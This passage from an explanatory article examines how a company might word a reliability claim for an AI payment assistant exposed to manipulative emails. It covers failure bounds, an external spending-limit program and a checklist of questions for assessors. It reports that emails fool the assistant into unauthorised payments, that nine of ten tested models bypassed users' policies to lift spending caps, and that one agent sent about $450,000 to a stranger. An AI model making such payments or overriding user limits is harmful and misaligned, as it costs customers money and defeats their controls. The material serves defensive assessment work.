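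The attack figures are averages over all customers. For a customer whom attackers have singled out, the relevant figure is the 3% for each attacker.

### A payment limit outside the model

Suppose the company puts a short program between the assistant and the bank. The program blocks any payment over $50 and any payment that would take a customer's total for the month above $200. The assistant can still make an unauthorised payment of $40, and the bound of 1,020 per million still applies to such payments. But if the program works correctly, no customer can lose more than $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, however many emails fool the assistant.

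The company now has two claims to make. One is about how often small unauthorised payments happen, and the test results can support it. At 1,020 per million, the customer with 50 emails a day could still lose up to $930 a year in 19 payments, which few people would accept. At 36 per million, the figure is about $33 a year. The limit therefore makes a weaker reliability target tolerable, but the company still needs to test the neglected emails.

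The other claim, that no payment above the limit gets through, depends on the program rather than the model. If the company puts the chance of a flaw in the program at 1%, Littlewood and Rushby's rule for a possibly perfect backup gives at most about ten such payments per million emails, provided the assistant and the program share no faults. Against attackers, the bound is the 1% itself. Ten million more tests of the assistant would not change the 1%, but a proof that the program is correct might.

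In Uchibeke's experiment, 140 of 76,842 runs with the models alone ended in a payment to a forbidden recipient. When a program checked each payment against a list of approved recipients, none of 69,297 runs did. The check still let a payment through in 25,370 of those runs. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but he scored the outcomes from payment records and published the data. All the messages were attacks, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the check would block a legitimate payment.

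The assistant must not be able to change the limit. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that nine of ten leading models tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed their users' policies to lift spending caps. According to *AgentBank* (2026), a manipulated agent can spend everything in its wallet unless something below the model enforces a limit. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a guard for digital-asset trading that includes a total budget, which, like the monthly total here, caps the loss from a series of small payments.

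A fixed limit also works whether the agent was tricked or made a mistake. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent that sent digital tokens worth about $450,000, by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. The operator reported this as an error, but a $50 limit would have stopped the payment in either case.

### Wording the claim

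The company could truthfully advertise "no failures in ten million tests", but many readers would infer a failure rate thousands of times lower than the evidence supports. A careful claim can be short. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), which tests a system that turns written requirements into formal engineering models, reports no failures in 604 cases. It claims a failure rate below about 0.5% at 95% confidence, and only for cases drawn from the mixture of prompts and models it tested.

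The payment company has more to disclose. Its evidence, before any extra tests on the neglected emails, supports a claim like this:

> At most 1,030 emails in a million lead version 4.1 of the assistant to make an unauthorised payment, for emails like those its customers received from September to November 2026. This figure combines three test results, with a joint confidence of 95%. It assumes that at most 0.1% of emails are of kinds the tests left out, that at most one email in 10,000 is an attack, and that attackers are no more capable than the 100 experts who each attacked the assistant for about five hours. A separate program limits payments to $50 each and $200 a month per customer, and the company estimates a 1% chance that this program has a flaw. The claim expires on 1 March 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the payment program.

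### Questions to ask about a reliability claim

Zhao lists ten things that an assessor has to settle before estimating a model's reliability, including the unit of testing, the grader and the lifetime of the claim. A reader can turn them into questions, and add some about attackers and safeguards:

1. What counts as a failure, and is the rate per reply, per task or per year of use?
2. Whose use do the test inputs represent, and how did the testers choose them?
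3. How many separate people, documents or conversations did the inputs come from?
4. What share of real use did the tests leave out, and how does anyone know?
5. Who or what graded the outputs, and how many known failures did the grader catch?
6. How many failures did the testers find, and how many earlier versions failed the same test?
7. What is the upper bound, and what is the joint confidence of all the results behind it?
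8. Which figures are judgements, and what happens to the bound if each of them is ten times worse?
9. How many attackers tried, for how long, and could they learn from one another?
10. Which safeguards were switched on, and can the model change or bypass them?
11. Which version did the testers use, and what changes would end the claim?
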